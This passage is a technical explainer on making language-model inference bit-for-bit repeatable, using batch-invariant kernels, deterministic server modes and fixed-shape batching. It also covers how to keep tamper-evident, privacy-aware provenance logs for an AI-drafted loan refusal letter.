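y = w x / √(mean of x²)

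The mean requires summing the whole list. The batch-invariant kernel always assigns each token's list to a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.

A standard matrix multiplication kernel chooses how to divide the work based on the size of the matrices, while a batch-invariant kernel divides it the same way for every size. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss at peak speed with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model and GPU.

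Attention is harder, because a long text has too many earlier tokens for one core to handle. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts, so it always divides those 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

Server software can undo this by cutting up long prompts. SGLang reads prompts in chunks of, for example, 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk has room for only 2,192 tokens of the second, so another customer's prompt determines where the lender's is cut. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to fix this by cutting only at multiples of the attention kernel's part size.

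In the first demonstration, Qwen3-8B generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines Lab improved the attention kernel.

### The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM

SGLang and vLLM now offer batch-invariant kernels, which the operator can turn on when starting the server. LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode with prompts of different lengths taken from one long text. Over 50 trials, the standard mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, and the deterministic mode gave one. The first release supported only dense models, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B among its examples. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists several tested MoE models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but still describes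 the feature as beta.

Both modes also work above temperature zero if the request includes a seed. SGLang uses Gumbel-max sampling for this.

However, Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p. The outputs stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. A lender could therefore get a different letter because another customer had chosen different sampling settings.

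The guarantee can also fail on particular hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on L4 GPUs with batch invariance turned on, but passed on other GPUs.

### Generate, verify and roll back

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their occasional mismatches. Suppose the lender's letter has reached "because of your":

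1. The server writes the next few dozen tokens in an ordinary batch, beginning with "short", but doesn't send them to the lender yet.
2. It runs these tokens through the model again in a single pass with a fixed number of tokens. Most kernels add in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so this pass gives the same result every time.
3. If the pass confirms all the tokens, the server releases them. If it picks "late" where the first run wrote "short", the server keeps "late", deletes everything after it and continues from there.
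4. The server also replaces its stored attention calculations with those from the second pass, because the old rounding errors could affect later tokens.

The server processes the original prompt separately from other requests, so the starting point is repeatable too. Every check produces at least one confirmed token, so the letter always gets finished.

LLM-42 checks only the requests marked as deterministic. When one request in a batch of 11 needed deterministic output, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second, while LLM-42 slowed it to 911.

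Checking more tokens at once is more efficient per token, but each mismatch wastes more work. Recomputation was 6.8% with 32 tokens per check and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. They tested only a dense model. *CoRun* later found that LLM-42 rejected 24% of the quickly generated tokens for the dense Qwen3-32B and 45% for the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B. A plausible reason for the difference is that rounding can change the choice of experts.

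### Fixed shapes

*CoRun* (August 2026) also relies on kernels that give repeatable results for inputs of the same shape, but it fixes the shape from the start, so there is nothing to check afterwards. Most kernels are position-invariant. If F is a kernel, X a batch of n requests and P any reordering of them, then

F(PX) = P F(X)

Moving a request to another place in the batch moves its result but doesn't change it. This holds only while n stays the same.

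CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and pads the batch at every generation step with empty slots to a fixed size, 256 requests in its tests. It ties random draws to the request rather than to the request's position in the batch. A few operations whose results depend on that position need a fixed order of additions.

In one measurement with 32 requests, a writing step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard vLLM, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. But when only one request was active, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padding exceeded 64 places. Prompts also have to wait for each other, and when 256 requests arrived at once, the server spent the first 30 seconds reading prompts and wrote no further tokens. CoRun would suit a lender that writes thousands of letters overnight better than one whose customers are waiting in a chat. The repeatability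 test covered only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each, so the claim that longer texts also repeat exactly depends mainly on the mathematical argument.

BlockLock (November 2026) lets prompts share a batch while the model processes them. Ordinary software pads all prompts to the length of the longest, so the batch's shape depends on other customers' prompts. BlockLock's main mode fixes the number of rows and the width of each row, which is a multiple of 64 tokens. A prompt of 700 tokens might always occupy a row of 704. The other requests can change as long as they fit into their rows.

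A second mode, meant for checking a single answer, packs all the prompts into one long row with the protected prompt at the end. Filler takes up any unused space, so the protected prompt never moves. The server then continues only the protected request.

Both modes gave identical outputs in every test, while ordinary padding did so in only 53% of comparisons. Qi and colleagues tested only dense models and don't guarantee the same result for a different number of rows.

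### Fixed kernel selection

Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from the finding that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. It therefore only has to stop the batch from affecting which kernels and settings the server chooses:

1. Developers write the server's selection rules as a small program.
2. Detent finds the fewest values it has to fix so that nothing about the batch can affect the selection. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs nine: three each for attention, for sums across GPUs and for the experts.
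3. It tests different values on sample traffic and picks the fastest. This took 10 to 19 minutes per type of traffic.
4. The server keeps these values while it runs.

Detent passed all its batch-invariance tests with dense and MoE models, on one to eight GPUs. It also repeated 512 sampled answers bit for bit for each of three models. Tuning values chosen for one type of traffic made another type take up to 4.17 times as long. Changing these values can also change the text, so if the host retunes Detent in June, it needs the March values to repeat a letter from March.

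### Costs

| Method | Model and hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 texts |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 24% to 46% more time for 256 requests, with the two faster attention programs |
| LLM-42 | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | 911 tokens per second instead of 931, with one deterministic request in 11 |
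| CoRun | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3; GPU type not stated | 15% to 324% more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode |
| BlockLock, main mode | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, one A6000 | 5.4% to 6.9% more time than standard vLLM for four requests |
| Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal latency per token |
| SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes, in Detent's tests | the same | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal latency per token |

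These figures can't be ranked against each other because the models, hardware and measures differ. Even within Detent's tests, the largest gaps come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. Xin and colleagues reran two cases at loads each server could sustain, and the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

The software also changes quickly. SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on the version that Xin and colleagues used as on the older version that LLM-42 is built on. This helps explain why Gond and colleagues usually found LLM-42 faster than that mode, even when every request needed an exact result, while LLM-42 was slower in the later tests. Detent has the best published results for large models on several GPUs, including an MoE model, but its users have to write the selection rules, whereas the built-in modes need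 only a start-up option.

### What has to stay the same

All these methods remove the influence of other requests, and none of them removes the influence of the machine. An exact repeat of the letter needs:

- the same prompt, down to the token, including any text the host adds
- the same weights in the same number format
- the same build of the server software, with the same kernels
- the same type of GPU
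- the same degree of parallelism, meaning the number of GPUs that share the model's calculations
- the same temperature, top-k and top-p, seed and method of drawing tokens
- the same fixed values, such as CoRun's 256 places, BlockLock's row width and number of rows, or Detent's tuned settings

If the host replaces its A100s with H100s, reruns on the new server can all produce the same letter, but one that differs from the letter of 14 March. To avoid this, the host could keep or rent an A100 machine and install the March software on it. Changing the number of GPUs causes the same problem, although Xin and colleagues cite a set of kernels called TBIK that keeps the order of additions the same across different numbers of GPUs.

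Software emulation can sometimes replace the missing hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces the exact rounding of several Nvidia GPUs in software. The original server doesn't need a deterministic mode if its kernels produce the same results each time they run on the same inputs and someone has recorded the information needed for the recalculation. For the lender's letter, that information would include the batch conditions, which most hosts don't keep.

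### Hosted services

A lender that runs an open model itself can turn on the deterministic mode in SGLang or vLLM. A lender that uses a hosted model is limited to what the host offers. OpenAI promises only "(mostly)" deterministic outputs for a repeated seed, and tianpan.co describes a team that built its software tests on a hosted model's seed even though the provider had documented it as "best-effort".

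At least one hosting provider makes a stronger promise. EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* describes an interface for open models that returns bit-for-bit identical output for the same request. Users have to ask for access. At launch, the service supported OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports about 1.8% added latency and identical outputs on separate H100 machines, but these are the company's own figures.

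EigenAI uses repeatability to check its operators, who publish encrypted results that anyone can challenge for a limited time. After a challenge, other machines rerun the request and compare the outputs byte for byte. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes a public version for open models, in which independent organisations rerun the models and publish hashes of the results. Neither arrangement covers closed models.

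### Repeatable answers and varied answers

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to deterministic inference because a language model defines a distribution of answers, and a single fixed answer hides the rest. They argue that tests with one answer per prompt overestimate reliability and miss rare but dangerous outputs, and that methods that compare several lines of reasoning work worse under deterministic inference. They would rather keep the distribution and the meaning of the answers the same from run to run, but they accept that bitwise repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

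The objection is strong against using greedy decoding as the only test of a model, because close alternatives never appear. It is much weaker against repeatable serving, which doesn't require greedy decoding. With SGLang, different seeds give different answers, and reusing a seed gives the same answer again. The lender could generate 100 letters with 100 recorded seeds, count how many name the job first to see how the answers are distributed, and later reproduce any of the letters.

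The lender has to choose the seeds before it sees the letters, because otherwise it could keep trying seeds until a letter gave the reason it preferred. It also has to set them itself, because SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless a request specifies another. A lender that never changes the seed gets the same letter every time it runs the same prompt, at any temperature.

### What an exact repeat of the letter would prove

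If the host restores the March set-up and reproduces all 250 tokens of the letter, that is strong evidence that the recorded model, prompt and settings are enough to produce the letter, and that nobody edited the text afterwards. A coincidental match is very unlikely if the letter has many points where other tokens were also likely.

The match doesn't prove that every detail of the record is correct. If passage A had little influence, the host might get the same letter from a prompt without it. A failed repeat proves even less, because a new version of one kernel can change the text as easily as a false entry in the record. Reproducing the letter exactly also doesn't make it a more accurate account of the lender's decision.

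A server that repeats runs exactly makes it easier to test the influence of passage C. If the host removes only that passage and the letter changes, neither new random draws nor other customers' requests can have caused the change. One pair of letters shows the effect for only one seed, so the host would have to repeat the comparison with other seeds to learn how often passage C changes the reasons.

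## What a provenance log should record

A lender that can't repeat a run can still keep a good record of it, and with a hosted model that record may be all it has. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers re-sent three requests, byte for byte and with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company. None of the four calls they could compare produced the same text, while all 34 calls on a server they controlled did. The hosted responses had no system fingerprint, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the host had used the seed.

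### Why the saved output comes first

For *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, Panossian (2026) sent 320 requests at temperature 1 to two dated GPT snapshots. Anyone can rerun the analysis on the released responses and get exactly the same numbers. Sending the requests again would produce a new sample, if the provider still offers those models.

Hosted models can disappear quickly. The measurements of hosted models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ended on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models it names were no longer available, including the one in second place in its main ranking. The paper recommends treating the raw outputs as the primary artifact and dating every measurement. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a climate study, treats its archived outputs as the definitive record of each run and says a rerun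 should reproduce the substance but not the wording.

In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a study that used models as stand-ins for people in games, a single command verifies 4,916 runs from saved text without calling a model. For one part of the study, the software rebuilds every prompt from its parts, checks that its hash matches a saved one, rereads the saved answers and recalculates the results. A lender could do the same with its March letters. If the template, the customer file and the logged passages produce a prompt with the recorded hash, the lender knows that its list of the prompt's parts is complete.

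Baltes and colleagues recommend much of this in their research guidelines, first submitted in 2025 and revised in June 2026. They say researchers should, among other things, report model versions and settings, document the prompts and the system around the model, and provide session traces, which are logs of the interaction and of what the software did. They cite a review of 72 papers that found at least one problem specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems.

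A lender can log a letter at four levels of detail, each of which adds to the one before.

### Level 1: the letter as the customer received it

The lender saves the exact text, the time it was sent, the application it belongs to, and any change that staff or software made before sending it. It also saves the reason the model stopped writing, since a letter cut off by a length limit may lack its last paragraph. If an attempt fails, the lender records the cause. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the client program timed out after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. The study first concluded that two families of models were unreachable, but they may have been slow because they reason at length before answering.

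A log at this level lets the lender establish what it told the customer. If the lender also has the scoring program's record of the inputs, score and program version, it can check whether the stated reasons are true. This would catch the error in the invented letter, because time in the current job isn't among the inputs. Faithfulness is usually the hardest property to establish, but here it requires very little information about the language model, because a different program made the decision.

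The lender still can't tell why the assistant mentioned the job, or whether it would have done so on another run.

### Level 2: the exact prompt and every version

The log now includes the full prompt, the passages in their original order, and the version of everything used to assemble the prompt: the instructions, the policy, the retrieval index, the embedding model and the search settings. It also includes the temperature and other settings, the model names in the request and the response, and the host's identifier for the response. A versioned store can supply the March wording of passage C, but only the log shows that the search returned that wording.

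The best place to record the prompt is where it leaves the lender's network, because software between the assistant and the host can change a request. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that works this way. Panossian also retrieved the provider's record of each request's input, to compare it with what the study had sent. The provider's record may still omit instructions that the host adds.

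*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reran an earlier evaluation that had incomplete records. The saved summaries contained the temperature, top-p setting and length limit, and all three matched in the rerun. The summaries didn't contain the chat template, which is the pattern that joins the instructions and the user's message into one text, or the rules for when to stop generating. Nobody had saved a checksum of the model's weights either, so the study couldn't show that the rerun used the same weights that had produced the original answers.

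With level 2, the lender can show that passage C was in the prompt, in third place and in its March wording. While the host still runs the model, the lender can also remove the passage and generate new letters. The record alone doesn't show that passage C caused the sentence about the job, or how likely that sentence was.

### Level 3: tokens, probabilities and the seed

The log should record token identifiers, which are the numbers the model processed, as well as the text, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. The token probabilities show how close the model came to writing something else. If "late" had a probability of 0.55 and "short" had 0.33 at the point where the letter gives its first reason, the lender can tell from a single run that chance played a large part in the choice, whereas a probability of 0.99 for "short" would mean that chance played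 almost no part.

The log must record whether its token probabilities are from before or after the software applied temperature and top-p. An auditor who confuses the two will misjudge how close the candidate tokens were in probability.

If the model is open, someone with the weights can check whether the recorded model, settings and seed account for the tokens in the letter. The lender still doesn't know which passage made "short" likely, or whether rounding on a busy server changed which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chose.

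### Level 4: expert choices and serving details

At the last level, the log contains the experts each layer used for each token, a checksum of the weights, the number format, the build of the server software, the kernels, and the type and number of GPUs. With this record, a host can repeat the run exactly or make newer software use the same experts. The host can also investigate whether two letters with the same prompt and seed differ because of the hardware, the software or the weights.

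On an ordinary server, the record would also have to include the shape of every batch the letter passed through. If the server limits how many tokens each expert accepts, the record would also have to include the content of other customers' requests, which the host can't hand over. A deterministic mode makes the run repeatable and removes the need to log this information.

The lender can keep level 1 and most of level 2 by itself. For the rest it depends on the host, which may treat its probabilities and server configuration as trade secrets. As a compromise, the host can keep these details and give the lender only their hash when it returns the letter. In a dispute, an auditor can inspect the details in confidence and check them against the hash. Panossian did something similar by withholding raw network records but publishing their hashes. A matching hash shows that the host hasn't changed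 the details since, but not that they were correct to begin with.

### One record and its size

Suppose the host runs Qwen3-30B-A3B in a deterministic mode, the prompt has 750 tokens (about 600 words), and the letter has 250 tokens. The record of the invented letter might look like this:

| Level | Field | Value | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record number, application, time sent | 417; A-20931; 14 March, 15:02:11 | 100 |
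| 1 | Letter | "We refused your application because of your…" | 1,200 |
| 1 | Reason for stopping; later edits | end of text; none | 50 |
| 2 | Prompt | full text as sent | 3,600 |
| 2 | Passages in order | A version 3, B version 2, C version 5 | 150 |
| 2 | Index, embedding model, search settings | identifiers; top three | 150 |
| 2 | Instructions and assistant software | template 12; build number | 100 |
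| 2 | Model requested and returned, host, response identifier | names and codes | 200 |
| 2 | Temperature, top-p, length limit | 1.0; 1.0; 400 tokens | 50 |
| 3 | Token identifiers | 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes | 4,000 |
| 3 | Probability of each letter token and of five alternatives | 250 × 44 bytes | 11,000 |
| 3 | Seed and sampling method | 90817; Gumbel-max | 50 |
| 4 | Expert choices | 999 × 384 bytes | 383,616 |
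| 4 | Checksum of weights, number format | hash; BF16 | 100 |
| 4 | Server build, kernels, deterministic mode | identifiers; on | 250 |
| 4 | GPUs | type and number | 50 |

The total is 404,666 bytes, or about 405 kilobytes, and the expert choices account for 95% of it. The model has 48 layers and picks 8 of 128 experts in each, so it makes

48 × 8 = 384 choices per token

Each expert choice is a number from 0 to 127 and fits into one byte, so the choices take 384 bytes per token. The last token of the letter is never fed back into the model, so only 999 of the 1,000 tokens have expert choices. Storing the choices for a request with 5,000 tokens in total would take about 1.9 megabytes.

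Storage is therefore a weak objection to recording the first three levels. A lender that sends a million letters a year would need about 21 gigabytes for these levels, which fits on a memory stick. Adding level 4 would bring the total to about 405 gigabytes.

The lender may not need to store the expert choices, because a server that repeats runs exactly will compute them again. Stored choices become useful when the host replaces its hardware or software and can no longer repeat old runs. Before it switches off the old server, the host could save the choices for the letters it still has to account for.

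### A server that already records this

Training software already collects most of these data. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a reinforcement learning system, has a session server between the program that runs a task and the engines that run the model. After each response, the server stores the token IDs of the prompt and output, the log-probabilities, and the chosen experts.

The trainer has to adjust the model on exactly the tokens the model generated. But software usually stores a conversation as messages and turns them back into tokens on the next turn. In doing so, it may split words differently, drop earlier reasoning or rewrite the arguments of a tool call. No error appears, and the model is then trained on text it never wrote. An auditor who rebuilds a prompt from a saved conversation faces the same problem.

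Miles compares each incoming message with the stored one and lets users choose how strict the comparison is. The loosest setting compares only the sender's role and the visible text, so if two turns differ only in their tool calls, Miles treats them as the same and keeps the stored version. The history can then contain a call that the assistant never made. If a lender's assistant used a tool call to look up a customer's file, the log could show the wrong lookup, so this setting would be unsuitable for an audit.

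Miles stores each expert choice as a 32-bit integer, which takes four bytes instead of one. RadixArk puts the total at about 60 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per layer. The expert choices for the loan letter would take 1.5 megabytes in this format. Recording them is optional in Miles, and RadixArk left it off in its main test, which trained a model with 744 billion parameters.

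Miles also confirms that every engine in a dedicated evaluation group has loaded the same weights before the group evaluates a new version of a model. Otherwise, an engine with old weights could answer some of the requests without anyone noticing. A host that updates hundreds of servers one after another runs the same risk, so each response should include the checksum as well as the product name.

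### PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry

A log is easier to search and to hand over if its fields follow a shared format. *PROV-AGENT* extends the W3C's provenance vocabulary to systems built on language models. It adds a type of agent for AI systems and an activity for each tool use and each model call. A model call is linked to the prompt and model it used and the response it generated. The model's details include its name, provider and settings such as temperature. Other entities describe where a step ran, down to the GPU, and how heavily it used the hardware.

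The developers tried it on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which GPT-4o chooses settings for each layer using simulation scores and earlier decisions. One wrong choice can affect every later layer. Because the records form a connected graph, an engineer can trace a bad decision back to the prompt and forward to everything that depended on it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection to the printer's sensors didn't exist yet.

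Following the links forward would help the lender most. Once it discovers that passage C applies only to loan officers, it can look up every letter whose prompt contained that passage. Some of those letters would be unaffected by the passage, because a link for use shows only that the passage was in the prompt, but the lender would know which letters to check.

The software that implements PROV-AGENT wraps the call to the model, so it records what the caller sends and receives. With a hosted model, this covers little beyond level 2. The software describes the agent only by name and identifier, although the format allows version details.

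OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software in general. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and linked spans form a trace of a whole request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a generative model. The span's fields include the model requested, the length limit and the seed, and the document describes requests with the same seed as "more likely to return same result".

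These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), writing on the website of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they still had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), another vendor, wrote in May that names and structures might still change but that the core concepts had settled. By default, existing software keeps using whichever older version it already supports, so two programs at the same lender may record the same fact under different names. Each record should therefore state the version of the conventions it follows.

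A lender should also check whether its monitoring saves the text of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* allows software to record this text but doesn't require it. Without the text, the trace shows that a call took place at 15:02 and how many tokens it could use, but not which passages were in the prompt.

Monitoring software and an audit log also handle failures differently. By default, if NovaFabric can't record a run, it notes the error and lets the run continue, so that the recorder never interrupts the work. This default makes sense for most software, but a lender that used it could send a refusal with no record. It would be safer to hold any letter that a customer may contest until the log has saved it.

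### Fingerprints for comparing runs

Hashes make it easy to find out whether two runs had the same inputs. Pipe-Works' *Interpretive Provenance Chain (IPC) and Hashing System*, the documentation of a small project that generates descriptions of game-like characters, combines the conditions of each run into one code:

ID = SHA-256(input hash : instruction hash : model : temperature : length limit : seed)

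SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 32-byte hash. If two letters have different IDs, the lender compares the parts and sees, for example, that only the instructions changed.

Two runs that share a Pipe-Works ID can produce different outputs for reasons other than the model's randomness, contrary to what Pipe-Works states, because the ID formula leaves out top-p, the server software, the hardware and the weights behind the model's name. The project also tidies texts before hashing them, by removing spaces at the beginning and end of each line of the instructions and sorting the fields of the input. This prevents false alarms, but spaces and field order can change the tokens that the model receives, so two prompts that lead to different letters could have the same hash. For an audit, the lender should hash the exact bytes it sent. It can keep a second hash of the tidied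 text for everyday comparisons.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

An ordinary log can be edited. Someone at the lender could replace "short time in your current job" with "high debt payments" after the customer complains. A survey by Wang and colleagues of 71 publications about tracing AI agents found that few of them reported traces protected against such edits.

A hash chain makes such a change visible. Each entry's hash covers the record and the hash before it:

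hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

The sign ‖ means joining the two. If someone edits record 417, h₄₁₇ changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The lender therefore has to regularly give the newest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time and never sees the letters. After that, anyone who compares the log with the signed hash will notice a change to any earlier record.

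Signatures, timestamps and log entries establish different things, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili keeps them separate in NovaFabric. A signature ties a record to whoever holds a certain key. A timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time. An entry in an append-only log makes it hard to remove the record without being noticed. If the signature is valid but nobody can establish whose key it is, the software reports the record as intact but not trusted.

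None of this can detect changes made before the log was sealed. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* acknowledges this limit in its archive, where checksums and outside timestamps protect the published database but can't rule out earlier changes. The host hadn't signed the individual responses, and the study hadn't chained their hashes as they arrived. If a lender seals its log every midnight, entries can remain unprotected for up to a day. The lender can shorten that period by hashing each letter on arrival and sending the newest hash out every few minutes.

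A Merkle tree lets the lender prove that one letter belongs to the log without revealing anyone else's. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. To check one letter among a million, an auditor needs the letter, the root and 20 other hashes (640 bytes in total), because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

Even an honest lender will sometimes need to correct a record. In Panossian's experiment, a local check timed out during three computations, and the software marked a whole stage as invalid although the data were complete. Panossian left the wrong entry in place and added an explanation. A lender can likewise append a correction that refers to record 417, so readers can see both the original entry and the reason for the change.

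### Personal data in the log

A complete log contains a lot of personal information about each customer. The prompt for the refused loan includes the applicant's income, debts and late payments, and the log is another copy that someone could steal or misuse. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires software that records prompts and responses to let users turn the recording off, and gives privacy as the first reason.

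Turning off the recording of prompts and responses limits what people can check later. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) used consumer-finance records from the CFPB and deliberately left the raw prompts and responses out of its published material. Readers can still check its counts and calculations, but they can't reconstruct every exchange with the model. Similarly, a lender that kept only statistics about its letters could report how often they mention a job, but it couldn't answer an individual customer's complaint.

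The lender can instead keep the personal text apart from the chain. It encrypts each customer's letters and prompts with a key unique to that customer and puts only hashes in the log. To erase a customer's data, it destroys the key. The lender can still verify the chain and show that a record existed, though not what it contained. To stop outsiders from using the hashes to confirm guesses at short entries, the software should add a long random number to each text before hashing and destroy that number along with the key.

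The token identifiers need the same protection as the text. Anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn them back into words, so if a lender deleted the letter but kept the level 3 record, the letter's text could still be recovered. The recorded alternatives can also reveal what the prompt contained.

### What legal rules ask for

The American rule on credit refusals requires the stated reasons to be accurate, so a lender can check its compliance by comparing its letter with the scoring program's record. The rule doesn't require the lender to generate the same letter again.

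Other rules require records of the system as a whole. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) compares several of them, and says the EU's AI Act requires record-keeping, logging and technical documentation sufficient to trace the behaviour of a high-risk system. Tracing behaviour is a weaker requirement than repeating it word for word. A level 2 log would document which model, instructions and passages the assistant used for each letter, even if the model no longer existed. A lender with European customers should check the Act for which duties already apply to it and how long it must keep its logs.

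Of the rules compared here, the 2011 guidance on model risk for US banks comes closest to demanding reproducibility. As Vandeventer and colleagues summarise it, banks should document a model well enough for a third party to understand and replicate its results. The scoring program easily meets this standard, since the same inputs always give 588. Whether the letter meets it largely depends on what "replicate" means. A lender could comply with a well-documented prompt and a test over many runs if the letter only has to give the same reasons, but most hosted models would fail if it has to use the same words.

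### Can a log repair the wrong kind of system?

Vandeventer and colleagues think that logging addresses the wrong problem. They argue that engineers who have to surround a language model with retrieval, checks, logs and human review before using it for important decisions have chosen the wrong kind of system. The paper calls this surrounding software an "exoskeleton". It proposes instead training models directly on an organisation's figures, so that they could return the source records behind every result. A language model would only translate questions and results into words. All three authors work with the company Duo Dimensio, and the paper describes a system of the kind it recommends.

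The paper goes too far in treating sampling as incompatible with reproducibility. It defines a system as reproducible if the same input, settings and release always give the same output. An open model on a server with a deterministic mode and a recorded seed meets that definition, as long as the hardware stays the same.

The point about tracing results to their sources holds up better. According to the paper, a database can return the records it used to compute a total, but methods that remove passages and measure the effect can only estimate what influenced a sentence. Even a log with all four levels only gives the lender a list of everything that went into the letter, without linking the sentence about the job to a particular item on that list.

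But the hypothetical lender already follows the paper's main advice, since a scoring program makes the decision and the language model only puts it into words. The false reason arose when the model wrote the explanation. The lender could prevent this by having the scoring program supply the reasons and letting the model write only the sentences around them. It would still need the log to show that the model had left the reasons unchanged.
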